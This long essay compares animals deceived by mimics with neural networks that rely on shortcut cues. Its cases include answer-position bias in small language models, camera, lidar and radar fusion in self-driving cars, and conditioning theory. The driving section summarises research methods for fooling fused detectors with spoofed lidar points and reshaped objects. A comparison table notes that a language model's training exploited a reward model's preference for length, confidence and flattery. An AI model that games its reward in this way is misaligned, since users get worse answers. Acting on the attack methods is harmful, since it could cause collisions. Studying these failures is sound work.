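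Some models could still work out the right answer but no longer used it to choose an option. An AI judge found that the 3-billion-weight Qwen model reasoned to the right answer and then chose a wrong option on 66 percent of the questions. A stricter check, which looked only at the last number in the reasoning, found this on 19 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge found it on 29 percent of the questions, which accounted for less than half of that model's errors, so its reasoning must often have failed too.

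These models answered single questions rather than acting over many steps, but their behaviour looks more like a habit than the CoinRun agent's does. Mishra and colleagues asked the most affected model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, to choose between a harmful way of making money and honest work. It chose the harmful option 84 percent of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. This was only one question, repeated 50 times, but swapping the options showed that their position determined the choice.

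The researchers then trained the affected models for 200 more steps with shuffled answer options. Some recovered almost completely on mathematics. But in two of the three training runs of Qwen2.5 1.5B, the model still chose A for about 84 percent of questions on other subjects, such as biology and logic.

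## Driving systems that combine camera, lidar and radar

The CoinRun agent relied on the end of the level because the coin was always there during training. Engineers try to keep self-driving cars from relying on a single cue by giving them several kinds of sensor. Combining the sensors' data is a close engineered counterpart of robust tracking. Rain, darkness and distance usually make the car's environment translucent, and it becomes hostile if somebody tries to deceive the car.

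### What the sensors measure

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light from each direction. Its image has enough detail to tell a pedestrian from a post, but it does not measure distance directly. Lidar sends out pulses of laser light, usually infrared, and times their return. A pulse that comes back after 200 billionths of a second has travelled 60 metres, so it hit something 30 metres away. Many pulses produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, which gets sparser with distance and contains no colour. Radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog and snow much better than light does. It measures distance and relative speed well but direction only coarsely.

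Sensor fusion means combining data from different sensors, here cameras, lidar and radar. Zhou, Wu and colleagues distinguish three kinds in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Early fusion joins the raw data, or simple features extracted from them, before a single network processes the result. Mid-level fusion gives each sensor its own network and merges the features these networks compute, often on a shared overhead map of the road. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately until near the end. For example, each sensor may produce its own list of objects, and a set of rules then merges the lists. Late fusion is easier to inspect and modify, but it can lose details that would have settled a doubtful case. Most recent designs use mid-level fusion.

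Another program, the tracker, links detections from successive frames. Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead, the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, and the sensors deliver ten frames a second. The tracker predicts that the car will be 29 metres away in the next frame, so it treats a detection at 29.1 metres as the same car. If the detector misses the car in one frame, the tracker can keep it on the list for a while. It can also ignore an object that appears in only one frame.

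### What fusion gains in bad weather

In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space*, Paek and Kong (2025) tested one network with different combinations of sensors on K-Radar, a dataset of drives in weather from clear to heavy snow. The table gives average precision for ordinary cars, which rises when a detector finds more of the real cars and reports fewer false ones. A perfect score is 100.

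| Sensors in use | All weather | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14.8 | no result |
| Radar | 47.3 | 56.5 |
| Lidar | 73.0 | 54.5 |
| Lidar and radar | 77.3 | 65.4 |
| All three | 79.3 | 65.8 |
| All three, camera damaged | 77.6 | 65.4 |
| All three, lidar damaged | 58.9 | 58.2 |

The two columns cover different scenes, so scores can be compared only within a column. In heavy snow, lidar and radar together scored about nine points more than either alone. The network used the same weights in every row. Paek and Kong had trained it on its errors with each of the seven possible combinations of sensors, so it learned to work when any one of them was missing. The camera contributed little, partly because the network used only one front camera and had a weak method for judging distance from its images.

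Fusion also helps in the dark, because lidar supplies its own light. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, simulated night by altering camera images from nuScenes, another collection of drives. At the darkest setting, the score of a camera-only detector fell from 34.3 to 2.0, while the score of a detector that combined cameras and lidar fell from 66.9 to 62.1.

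Adding a sensor can also make a system worse. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) added a camera to two detectors that already used lidar and radar, and sorted the K-Radar drives by how much snow, rain or fog obscured the image. The camera raised one detector's score from 77.0 to 81.5 when images were clear, but when they were completely obscured, it lowered that detector's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and the other's from 38.8 to 25.4.

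Park and colleagues then trained the detectors to estimate how reliable each part of the image was and to give less weight to the unreliable parts. The scores on obscured images returned to 59.0 and 38.4, almost exactly the detectors' scores without a camera. A second cue is therefore most useful to a system that can detect when the cue is no longer informative. The training worked only when it included labels for clear and obscured images. When the first detector had to learn reliability from its detection errors alone, its overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4.

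Many published results provide little evidence of how fusion methods perform in bad weather. *SAMFusion* (2025) points out that researchers typically test these methods only on data from good weather, and much of the bad weather in other studies is simulated.

### Objects that every sensor misses

If two sensors failed independently, the share of objects that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates. The reed warbler's cues must be independent in the same way before their likelihood ratios can be multiplied. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same nuScenes scenes, which contained 187,544 labelled objects. The fourth column of the table gives the product of the two detectors' miss rates.

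| Distance | Camera detector missed | Lidar detector missed | Both would miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7 percent | 15.6 percent | 2.9 percent | 5.2 percent |
| 10–30 m | 42.5 percent | 31.0 percent | 13.2 percent | 19.7 percent |
| 30–50 m | 62.1 percent | 42.9 percent | 26.6 percent | 35.2 percent |
| Over 50 m | 77.1 percent | 62.1 percent | 47.9 percent | 58.3 percent |
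| All distances | 53.6 percent | 39.8 percent | 21.3 percent | 31.2 percent |

The two detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Distance is one shared cause, because a distant object covers few pixels and returns few laser pulses. But the detectors also shared more misses than expected among objects at similar distances, so there must be other causes. Size is probably one of them, since both detectors missed 46 percent of bicycles but only 23 percent of cars. An object hidden behind a lorry would also be hard for both sensors to detect.

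The sensors still complement each other to some extent. The camera detector alone found 16.8 percent of traffic cones, which are small but brightly coloured, and only 2.9 percent of trucks. A fused network might also find some of the objects that both separate detectors missed, by combining evidence too weak for either. However, *BEVFusion* (2022) states that the fused network it describes cannot identify an object that neither sensor captures.

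Severe weather can disturb both the camera images and the lidar points across a whole scene, as did the snow that Zhang and colleagues simulated. In the heaviest snow, their standard fused detector scored 0.5 and their improved version scored 2.5.

### How one sensor comes to dominate

A network that receives data from several sensors may learn to depend mainly on one. Zhang and colleagues tested BEVFusion-MIT, an established detector that combines camera and lidar data, by switching off each sensor in turn. It scored 66.9 with both sensors, 56.2 without cameras and zero without lidar. Six other fused detectors in their comparison also scored 0.1 or less without lidar. A camera-only detector reached 32.6 on the same scenes, so the images contained information that BEVFusion-MIT could not use without lidar.

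The network did use the cameras when lidar was working, since its score fell by almost eleven points without them, but it had no way of using the images without lidar. One plausible reason is that lidar was always present in training, so the network never had to work without it. Another is that lidar gives positions so accurately that it may have removed most of the error from which the camera side could have learned, as the background did in the bird photographs. Some designs cannot fall back on cameras at all. Paek and Kong describe a detector that first finds objects with lidar and only then uses the camera, so it cannot run without lidar.

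One remedy is to withhold a sensor at random during training. On its own, this raised BEVFusion-MIT's score without lidar to 12.1 but reduced its score with both sensors to 56.1. Zhang and colleagues did better by first training the camera branch alone, then training the parts that combine the sensors while sometimes withholding one, and finally adjusting the whole network. Their detector, which also had some added components, scored 68.3 with both sensors, 63.6 without cameras and 32.8 without lidar, which is about what the camera-only detector achieved. Training the same network all at once gave only 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without lidar.

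*LiteFusion* (2025) lists excessive reliance on lidar among the limitations of existing designs. Some reliance is reasonable because lidar is better at locating objects in three dimensions. The detector in *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) scored 67.4 with both sensors and 64.5 with lidar alone, while the best camera-only result in that comparison was 35. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) presents a design meant to survive sensor failures, and even that design keeps most of its accuracy when all six cameras fail, with a score of 63.6. Lidar is a useful feature here rather than a spurious one, but the network has no substitute when the lidar fails.

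In systems with a camera and radar but no lidar, the camera tends to influence the output more than the radar does. Zhou and colleagues disturbed one sensor at a time in five such systems, two that detect objects and three that estimate the distance to everything in the image. The table compares the effects of the strongest ordinary blur of the front camera's images and the largest error they added to the radar's distances, 200 percent.

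| System | Measure | Change with blurred images | Change with false radar distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT | Detection score | −25 percent | −4 percent |
| CRN | Detection score | −25 percent | −8 percent |
| RC-PDA | Distance error | +130 percent | +21 percent |
| Cam&mmWave | Distance error | +417 percent | +13 percent |
| DORN | Distance error | +96 percent | +17 percent |

Part of the explanation is the order in which the detection systems use their sensors. They commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal. This filters out false radar measurements, but it also limits how much radar can correct camera errors. If blur in the image keeps the system from proposing a car, the system may discard a correct radar measurement of that car.

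The detection scores also levelled off at nearly the same value under several different kinds of blur. This may mean that the front image had become almost useless and that the remaining score came from the other, undisturbed cameras. If so, radar made up for very little of what the front camera normally contributes. The comparison does not show that radar is hard to deceive, because blur and radar errors have no common scale and the team did not tailor the disturbances to any of the networks.

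### Deceiving several sensors

Security researchers have often recommended sensor fusion as a defence. They argue that if an attacker can reach only one sensor, the others still provide the correct information, and some way of combining their data will recover it.

Combining camera and lidar protects against crude deception. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied lasers that make a lidar register points where there is no object. They tested eight lidar detectors, five of which also used cameras. When they placed false points without regard to the camera's view, some of the detectors that used both were fooled less than 1 percent of the time.

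The researchers then made the false lidar points consistent with the camera image, and all eight detectors were vulnerable. A camera gives the direction of a car but not its distance, so lidar points in the same direction at the wrong distance are still consistent with the image. Depending on the detector, the attack made it report a car that wasn't there, miss a real one or put a real one in the wrong place. The attacker needed to know roughly where a real object was, but not how the detector worked. Tracking objects across frames did not prevent the attack, because the false object could be made to move plausibly. In a simulator, the false detections affected how the car drove.

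The camera therefore constrained the deceiver only in the properties that a camera can measure. Radar would have added another measurement of distance, but these tests covered only cameras and lidar.

A deceiver can also exploit a network's reliance on one sensor. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) calculated false lidar points that would hide a car from a detector that combines lidar and camera data, even though the unaltered camera image still showed the car. In simulated tests on 100 cars, the success rate rose from 39 percent with the fewest false points to 99 percent with the most. Unlike Hallyburton's team, they assumed that the deceiver knew the detector's internal workings.

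In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021), Cao, Wang and colleagues tested whether one physical object could mislead both sensors. An object's shape affects both how it looks to a camera and how it reflects lidar's laser pulses. The team calculated changes to the shapes of three ordinary objects, including a traffic cone, so that detectors combining camera and lidar data would miss them. They digitally inserted each altered object into 100 real driving scenes and reported success rates above 90 percent against detectors from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware.

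The researchers also tested 3D-printed versions of altered objects. A lidar on a real vehicle missed one of these objects in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene, lidar and camera both missed an object at 85 to 90 percent of the 20 positions tested. The full-size physical test covered only lidar, so the evidence for deceiving both sensors together comes from digital scenes and the miniature. Designing the objects required full knowledge of the detector, although objects designed for one detector fooled another about 75 percent of the time. The detectors were open-source programs from 2021, so these success rates may not apply to commercial cars in 2026.

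The team considered deceiving each sensor separately, for example with stickers for the camera and a laser for the lidar, but this would have cost more and required precise timing. A single altered object can deceive all the sensors without these problems, much as one dye determines the signals of all five of a fly's colour receptors.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that driving systems explicitly check whether their sensors agree. A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to distrust, so they propose using earlier frames to predict what each sensor should now be detecting. They have not yet tested this proposal. It could help against blur or a failing radar, but a check for disagreement would be much less useful against deceptions that leave the sensors in agreement, such as the altered cone.

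### What the car does with the result

A fused detector, like a detector with one sensor, outputs a list of objects with their types, positions, sizes and directions. In Paek and Kong's system, the part that produces this list receives a map of the same size whichever sensors are working. A separate planning program uses the list to decide whether the car should brake, steer or continue.

Adding radar can keep another vehicle on the list of detected objects in heavy snow or improve the estimate of its position, but it gives the planner no new way to respond. In Sterelny's terms, it improves tracking without adding response breadth. Cao, Wang and colleagues tested the complete Apollo system in a simulator, driving it towards the altered cone 100 times. The simulated car hit that cone every time but never hit an ordinary one. Its planner could already avoid a cone if the detector had listed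 it.

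## What the animal and machine cases share and where they differ

In every case so far, a receiver depended on a cue that stopped being reliable. The table compares the main cases. "Optimiser" here means a process that searches for whatever scores well, and "designer" means a person who changed the situation on purpose.

| Receiver | Cue | What broke the link | What an error costs | How the receiver can adapt |
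|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male firefly | Delay before the answering flash | A mimic, the *Photuris* female | His life | Selection over generations |
| Reed warbler judging an egg | Look of the egg, cuckoo at the nest | A mimic, the cuckoo | The whole brood | Selection, and adjustment within a lifetime |
| Reed warbler feeding a chick | Open mouths and call rate | A mimic, the cuckoo chick | Weeks of feeding | Selection over generations |
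| Biting fly | Colour, probably blue against green | A designer, the trap maker | Its life | Selection over generations |
| Pneumonia network | Marks of the hospital | An unplanned change of hospital | A wrong diagnosis for a patient | Retraining |
| Bird classifier | Background | A designer, who pasted birds onto new backgrounds | A lower test score | Retraining |
| Reward model | Length, confidence, flattery | An optimiser, the language model's training | Worse answers for users | Retraining, sometimes in rounds |
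| CoinRun agent | End of the level | A designer, who moved the coin | A missed reward | Retraining |
| Driving system | Shape, as camera and lidar record it | A designer, who altered a cone | A collision, so far only in a simulator | Retraining |

The animals suffer the consequences of their own errors. A male firefly that lands beside a *Photuris* leaves no more offspring, so his error slightly changes the next generation. When the pneumonia network misreads an X-ray, any harm falls on the patient, and the network's weights don't change. To correct the network, somebody has to notice the error, establish the right answer and add it to new training data.

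The biting fly is probably the animal most like the networks. Trap makers presented it with an object that was rare or absent while its response evolved, much as the researchers presented a network with an unfamiliar situation by moving the coin. The reed warbler judging an egg is the least like them, because individual birds reject fewer eggs when cuckoos become rare, and no network in the table can adjust in this way without retraining.

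### How cues compete during learning

Animals and networks can come to depend on the wrong cue for the same reason. Once one cue predicts the outcome, there is little error left to correct, so they learn little about the other cues. Psychologists found this in classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another.

In *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, Gluck and Bower (1988) describe the best-known experiment on blocking, which Leon Kamin published in 1969. Kamin paired a light with a shock until the animals had learned the connection, then presented the light and a tone together, again followed by the shock. The earlier training blocked learning about the tone: these animals learned hardly anything about it, while animals with no earlier light training did learn about it. In overshadowing, both cues are new, and each becomes a weaker signal than it would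 have alone, though the more noticeable one gains more strength.

Blocking can make an animal ignore the more noticeable cue. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* gives the example of a squirrel that learns to find fallen fruit by the shape of a tree, in a season when the tree has no smell. The tree later develops a strong smell, but the squirrel already has a good cue, so it does not search for fruit when it encounters the smell with no tree in sight.

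Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained both effects in 1972 with one equation. Each cue *i* has an associative strength *V*ᵢ, which measures how strongly the animal expects the outcome when it detects that cue. After each trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

*ΔVᵢ = αᵢ · β · (λ − ΣV)*

Here *αᵢ* is the cue's salience, or how noticeable it is, and *β* is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. *λ* is the greatest strength the outcome can support, and is zero on trials without the outcome. *ΣV* is the total strength of all the cues present. The part in brackets is the animal's prediction error. The cues compete because they all share this error.

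Suppose *λ* is 1, and *α* times *β* is 0.3 for a bright light and 0.1 for a faint tone. If both are new, the error on the first trial is 1, so the light gains 0.3 and the tone 0.1. On the second trial the error is 0.6, and they gain 0.18 and 0.06. If the light has instead already had ten trials alone, its strength is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, and the error is only about 0.03 when the tone is added.

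| Trials with both cues | Both new: light | Both new: tone | Light trained first: light | Light trained first: tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| Very many | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The columns with two new cues show overshadowing, since either cue would have reached a strength of 1 on its own. The last column shows blocking. At every stage, the tone there has 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, of the strength it has when both cues are new, so more trials with both cues do not undo the blocking.

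### The same rule in a simple network

The simplest trainable network is a single unit that multiplies each input *aᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ* and adds up the products to give an output *o*. If the right output is *d*, a common measure of loss is half the squared error, ½(*d* − *o*)². Raising *wᵢ* slightly changes this loss at the rate −(*d* − *o*)*aᵢ*, so a small step that lowers it is

*Δwᵢ = β · (d − o) · aᵢ*

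Engineers call this the delta rule, and Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published it in 1960. For equally salient cues, it becomes the Rescorla–Wagner equation if each weight is an associative strength, each input is 1 when its cue is present and 0 when it is absent, and *d* is *λ* when the outcome occurs and 0 when it does not. The output is then *ΣV*. In *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* (1987), Sutton and Barto recall pointing out this near-identity in 1981.

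Salience also has a counterpart in the network, which is the strength of the input. If a cue enters with strength *aᵢ* rather than 1, it contributes *aᵢwᵢ* to the output, and this contribution changes by *aᵢ²β*(*d* − *o*) at each step. A cue that is twice as strong therefore gains influence four times as fast.

Larger networks show similar effects. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), networks trained on several equally predictive cues still relied on some more than others, such as colour more than orientation, which resembles overshadowing. Brown and Young trained maze agents on one object and then on another that shared a feature with it. The agents showed something like blocking, since the shared feature left them less to learn about the second object's new feature.

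Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, tested whether early training could protect a network from a shortcut. They laid a texture over small photographs of ten kinds of object and varied how often the texture matched the object. Each test picture had a texture that belonged to a different object. Networks trained with textures that matched at the chance rate of 10 percent gave the texture's label for 6.8 percent of the test pictures. When the textures matched 75 percent of the time in training, the networks did so for 74.7 percent.

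The first group did not resist a texture that became reliable later, although it should have if blocking worked here as it did for the tone. After one pass through training data with a highly predictive texture, those networks followed the texture 82.7 percent of the time, and after 48 passes they always did. The Rescorla–Wagner equation suggests this happened because the networks had identified the object in only 30.5 percent of the test pictures, which left most of the error for the texture to remove. Early training gave more protection in an easier task with handwritten digits. After one pass of texture-biased training, one small network still recognised 95.4 percent of digits with conflicting textures if the textures had matched only a quarter of the time at first, compared with 48 percent if they had always matched.

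### Where the match ends

In the light and tone example, the two cues always occur together, so nothing in training can correct the unequal split. Suppose the light sometimes appears without the tone, and no shock follows. The delta rule will gradually move all the strength to the tone, because only that removes the error. Training with enough of these exceptions can thus correct a single unit's early reliance on the wrong cue.

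Deeper networks less reliably learn to favor the more accurate feature over a stronger one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on inputs containing a core feature that indicated the right answer 90 percent of the time and a shortcut that was stronger but less accurate. Networks that only multiplied and added were relatively unbiased. Networks with one layer of units that also applied a nonlinear step, such as replacing negative sums with zero, could prefer the shortcut, and more layers increased this bias. The Rescorla–Wagner equation captures the competition for error that produces gradient starvation, but it has no nonlinear layers, so it leaves out this other cause of shortcut learning.

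The animal evidence is also less consistent than the equation suggests. Maes, Krypotos and colleagues (2018), in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, defend their 15 rodent experiments, none of which produced blocking, and argue that when blocking occurs is poorly understood. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, replies that the choice of stimuli and control procedure may explain the failures.

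Psychologists also disagree about salience. Rescorla and Wagner treated it as fixed. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), whose program *PALMS* simulates five models of conditioning, describe two rival views in which it changes with experience. One holds that animals learn faster about cues that have predicted well, and the other that they learn faster about cues whose consequences are still uncertain. Experiments support both.

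A more basic limit is that many animal detectors are inherited. No *Photinus* male has been shown to learn the right delay by courting the wrong females and correcting his error. The Rescorla–Wagner equation can't explain why males use timing and not colour, because that depends on which males left offspring over many generations. The equation fits better where experience shapes the response, as it probably does in some egg-rejecting birds. Sterelny allows for both inherited and learned detectors. As Spurrett notes, he thinks animals can acquire a detection system by simple associative learning.

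### What selection counts and what training counts

Natural selection and network training both favour whatever does better on average. Selection averages the effects of behaviour on reproduction, while standard training averages a loss that does not depend on what an error leads to after the network has answered.

Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, model how responding to a cue affects an animal's fitness. Their example is a jellyfish that swims away when touched, which saves its life if a predator touched it and wastes energy otherwise. To calculate the animal's fitness, they multiply the gain or loss from each outcome by how often that outcome occurs, add the results, and subtract the fitness lost by running its senses.

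The two averages can be far apart. Suppose that 5 of every 100 touches come from a predator, and that missing a predator does 100 times as much harm as fleeing from a harmless touch.

| Rule | Predators missed | False alarms | Errors per 100 touches | Cost per 100 touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flee only from strong touches | 25 percent | 1 percent | 2 | 126 |
| Flee from moderate touches too | 2 percent | 20 percent | 19 | 29 |
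| Flee from every touch | 0 | 100 percent | 95 | 95 |

The first rule is right 98 percent of the time, but the jellyfish would do better to flee from everything. Selection would therefore favour always fleeing, while training that only counted errors would favour the first rule. Turner and colleagues use this kind of bias to explain why animals with good senses often act against what their senses indicate.

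Developers can make training account for the harm different errors cause by giving some errors more weight in the loss. Gluck and Bower mention the expected cost of errors as an alternative to the squared error. Developers can also leave training unchanged and lower the probability threshold for acting on the network's output. With the numbers above, fleeing is the better choice whenever the probability of a predator exceeds 1 in 101. Changing the threshold is the same kind of adjustment as a warbler's stricter cut-off for odd eggs, but it works only if the network's probabilities are accurate, and a shortcut can make them badly wrong.

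The difference matters most for rare exceptions where mistakes do serious harm. Ordinary training gives an X-ray showing a collapsed lung but no chest drain no more weight than one showing both, although the untreated patient needs the diagnosis more. Selection can make male fireflies cautious even where few of the flashes answering theirs come from predators imitating females.

### Moving targets and fixed ones

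Cuckoos and their hosts evolve in response to each other, but a deployed network usually stays the same until its developers retrain it. An attacker can therefore try one input after another, and an input that succeeds will work on every copy of the network. Individual hosts differ, so an egg that deceives one prinia may look obviously wrong to her neighbour.

Language models with fixed weights can still learn associations from the text they are processing. *Attention as Conditioning* (Qiao, 2025) shows that one design, DeltaNet, updates its temporary memory by exactly the Rescorla–Wagner rule, and that blocking appears in trained versions of it. The more common softmax design has no exact counterpart among the conditioning models. Because this learning does not change the weights in either design, it does not by itself correct a shortcut learned in training.

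Developers can correct a network's weakness before anyone exploits it, but only if they know about it, whereas selection acts on the firefly's errors whether or not anyone notices them.

Most of the networks in this comparison also failed without a deceiver, and this affects which remedies are likely to work. Adding a second cue often helps against an unplanned change, because the change may leave that cue intact, but a deceiver may be able to fake both cues.

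Mimicry also tends to limit itself. If most of the answering flashes in a meadow came from predators, male fireflies that approached them would leave few offspring, and the signal would lose its value to the predators. An unplanned change, such as a change of hospital, has no such limit and can alter every X-ray that a network receives from one day to the next.

Animals also fail when nothing is deceiving them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes rats that seemed to navigate a maze by small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. They were using the smell of the paint. Psychologists call this unintended cue learning. It resembles the pneumonia network's failure more closely than mimicry does, because the rats learned their cue, nobody set out to deceive them, and their success misled the experimenters.

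### Is any animal a detection system?

Spurrett doubts that any real organism is a pure detection system, and some of Sterelny's own examples are more flexible than his definition allows. If Spurrett is right, a comparison between pure detection systems and neural networks might seem to be a comparison with something that doesn't exist.

Spurrett answers that the idealisation is still useful for working out the drawbacks of a simple control system, how others can exploit it, and which small changes would improve it. The comparison also works without a pure case, as long as the response depends heavily on one cue. Experimenters can measure this dependence by changing the cue while holding the rest fixed. James Lloyd did so with a flashlight and several *Photinus* males. Park and colleagues did so with textures, and found that even when a texture had matched the object perfectly in training,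 simple classifiers built on existing networks followed the texture in 85.5 percent of pictures where the two conflicted. Neither the firefly nor the network is a pure detection system, but both are close enough that a deceiver can exploit them or a change of setting can make them fail.

If this reply is right and dependence on one cue is a matter of degree, then the step from a detection system to robust tracking is too. Anyone who claims that an animal or a network has taken that step should specify for which task and by how much.

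### Is a spurious feature really spurious?

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) raise the second objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They altered photographs very slightly so that a network took, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled the altered photograph "cat". To a person, nearly all the resulting labels were wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these photographs and labels did far better than chance on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The faint patterns that had fooled the first network must therefore carry real information about cats and dogs. People cannot see these patterns, but on this view, calling them spurious only expresses a preference for the features we use ourselves.

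Li and colleagues list three definitions of "shortcut" in current use. A shortcut may be a feature that fails when the data change, one that has no causal connection with the answer, or one that a small deliberate alteration can reverse. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found meet the third definition but not necessarily the first.

The label depends on the intended use, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. Once someone has specified what the network will be used for, whether the feature still helps is a question of fact. A faint pattern is a good feature for sorting holiday photographs, where nobody tampers with it, but it may not be for a security camera that people will try to deceive. The usefulness of the firefly's cue likewise differs between a Mexican site without *Photuris* and a forest where *Photuris* females hunt.

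A network can also rely too heavily on a feature that is truly predictive. Hermann and colleagues account for this by comparing each network with the best possible classifier for the same data. When the core feature and the shortcut are correlated, the best classifier may use both, so they count a network's reliance on the shortcut as bias only to the extent that it exceeds that classifier's.

The objection leaves one difference between the animals and the machines. People decide what a network is for, and they can disagree about it. A hospital might want accurate scores, for example, while a doctor wants evidence from the lungs. But a male firefly that answers the wrong flash has made an error by a standard nobody chose, his own survival and reproduction, whatever anyone thinks of the cue.

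## Whether tracking by many cues makes an animal more of an agent

A warbler that judges eggs by several cues is harder for a cuckoo to deceive than one that relies on colour alone. Whether it is also more of an agent depends on what agency requires, and philosophers disagree about that. Some require beliefs and desires, some require behaviour that keeps returning to the same goal, and others require only that the whole animal acts, rather than one of its organs.

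### Tracking and belief

Sterelny (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, sets a demanding standard by defining an intentional agent as one whose behaviour we explain by both its beliefs and its preferences. He argues that competition and predation were the main reason animals went from detecting features of the world to representing it. Others, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had argued that intelligent behaviour seldom needs an internal model of the world. Sterelny objects that their examples mostly concern the inanimate world, where nothing gains by misleading the animal.

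In Sterelny's 2003 book, robust tracking lets a warbler tell more reliably whether an egg is foreign, while response breadth would let it do more than one thing about the egg. Belief requires response breadth because a belief is not tied to any one action. *Decoupled Representation* (2005), a blog post on the book, quotes Sterelny's description of true beliefs as a "fuel for success", a store of information that helps with many different actions. An ant that detects oleic acid has no such store, because it identifies the corpse and carries it out in a single step and cannot use the information for any other aim.

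More cues do not in themselves give an animal beliefs. *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution* (Autzen, 2017) puts the reed warbler in the same class as the cockroach, because in both, what the animal registers leads to one kind of behaviour. According to *Decoupled Representation*, Sterelny grants that a single cue could in principle feed a decoupled representation, a state that can guide many actions. He thinks evolution is unlikely to produce this, because such a state has to be dependable and a single cue usually is not.

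On this reading, robust tracking helps explain why belief-like states evolved but is not part of what makes them belief-like. If Spurrett is right that Sterelny requires both robust tracking and response breadth, then tracking by several cues is necessary for decoupled representation but not sufficient.

The blog post also questions Sterelny's claim that decoupled representation is "nothing but very broad-banded response". An animal might have many responses, each to a different immediate stimulus, without any decoupled state. Another might consult its long-term memory only to make a yes-or-no decision, and so have a decoupled state but few responses.

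### Finer perception or different motives

Papineau points out that one can redescribe the vervet monkey's varied responses to a martial eagle as finer perception. Perhaps the monkey registers "eagle close by", "eagle in the middle distance" or "eagle far away", and has a fixed response to each. Sterelny replies to this objection in a footnote, saying that the representation of an eagle as such is still not tied to any one response. Papineau accepts this but proposes a criterion that avoids the difficulty.

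He defines a motivational state as one whose function is to produce a particular result, such as food or warmth. A representation is then decoupled if it leads to different behaviour when combined with different motives. An animal that sees a fruit tree may climb it when hungry and lie in its shade when hot. The animal may see exactly the same thing both times, so a more detailed description of the tree does not explain the difference.

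An animal may seem to pass this test but have two perceptions with one response each, climbing in response to the fruit and resting in response to the shadow. Frogs seem to work this way. Damage to a frog's visual system can separately impair prey-catching, obstacle avoidance or escape from threats, which suggests that each depends on different visual information.

Learning doesn't guarantee decoupling either. In stimulus–response conditioning, a rat links a bell with pressing a lever and presses whenever the bell rings, hungry or not. In response–outcome conditioning, it also learns that pressing brings food, so it presses only when hungry. It could also learn to pull a chain when it hears the same bell and is thirsty. Only response–outcome learning decouples the rat's perception of the bell in Papineau's sense. But an animal limited to stimulus–response learning could have response breadth,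 since it could learn to do one thing when a tree is near and another when the tree is far away.

Papineau argues that Sterelny's own explanation of some rat experiments commits him to accepting response–outcome learning in rats. If so, decoupling is much more widespread than Sterelny supposed when he conjectured that it might have begun with great apes keeping track of each other's minds.

An animal can also have decoupled perceptions without decoupled general knowledge. Rats can learn whether pressing a lever causes food to arrive, but no study has shown that they use this information for anything except pressing levers. Papineau suggests that this knowledge consists in the rat's readiness to press when hungry, so it cannot guide any other action. Decoupling, like robust tracking, therefore has to be assessed separately for each of an animal's states.

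### Whether nearly every animal qualifies

Christensen (2010), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argues that decoupled representation, properly understood, is ubiquitous among multicellular animals, and that Sterelny's definition does not capture what is belief-like about a state. The definition could be too generous. For example, an animal might withdraw from a touch when resting but ignore the same touch when feeding. It would then respond in more than one way to one registered state, and under different motives, but few people would say it believes something touched it.

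If Christensen is right, decoupling cannot mark a late step towards human-like agency. Walmsley, who defends Sterelny's scheme, accepts that it gives few details of how simple control develops into complex control, and that the boundary between input and output is sometimes less clear than it suggests. For example, inspecting a clutch is an action, but female Daurian redstarts that did it more often were also better at recognising a foreign egg.

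Other philosophers dispute whether representation needs any kind of decoupling. Ganson, in *A role for representations in inflexible behavior*, argues that a fixed response to a single stimulus can depend on a representation. He considers predators with an inborn tendency to avoid the bright colours of poisonous frogs. If harmless mimics replaced all the frogs, the predators would still avoid the colours. The philosopher Fred Dretske concluded that the information the colours once carried does not explain the behaviour, because the predators would behave the same way without it.

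Ganson replies that the information explains why the behaviour succeeds. When the share of poisonous frogs falls, avoiding them benefits predators less often, even though the causal chain from eye to muscle is unchanged. The same argument would apply to the male firefly, whose approach to a correctly timed flash succeeds less often where *Photuris* hunts. *Visual Perception and the Emergence of Minimal Representation* objects that such liberal accounts risk finding representations everywhere, in which case the notion would explain nothing.

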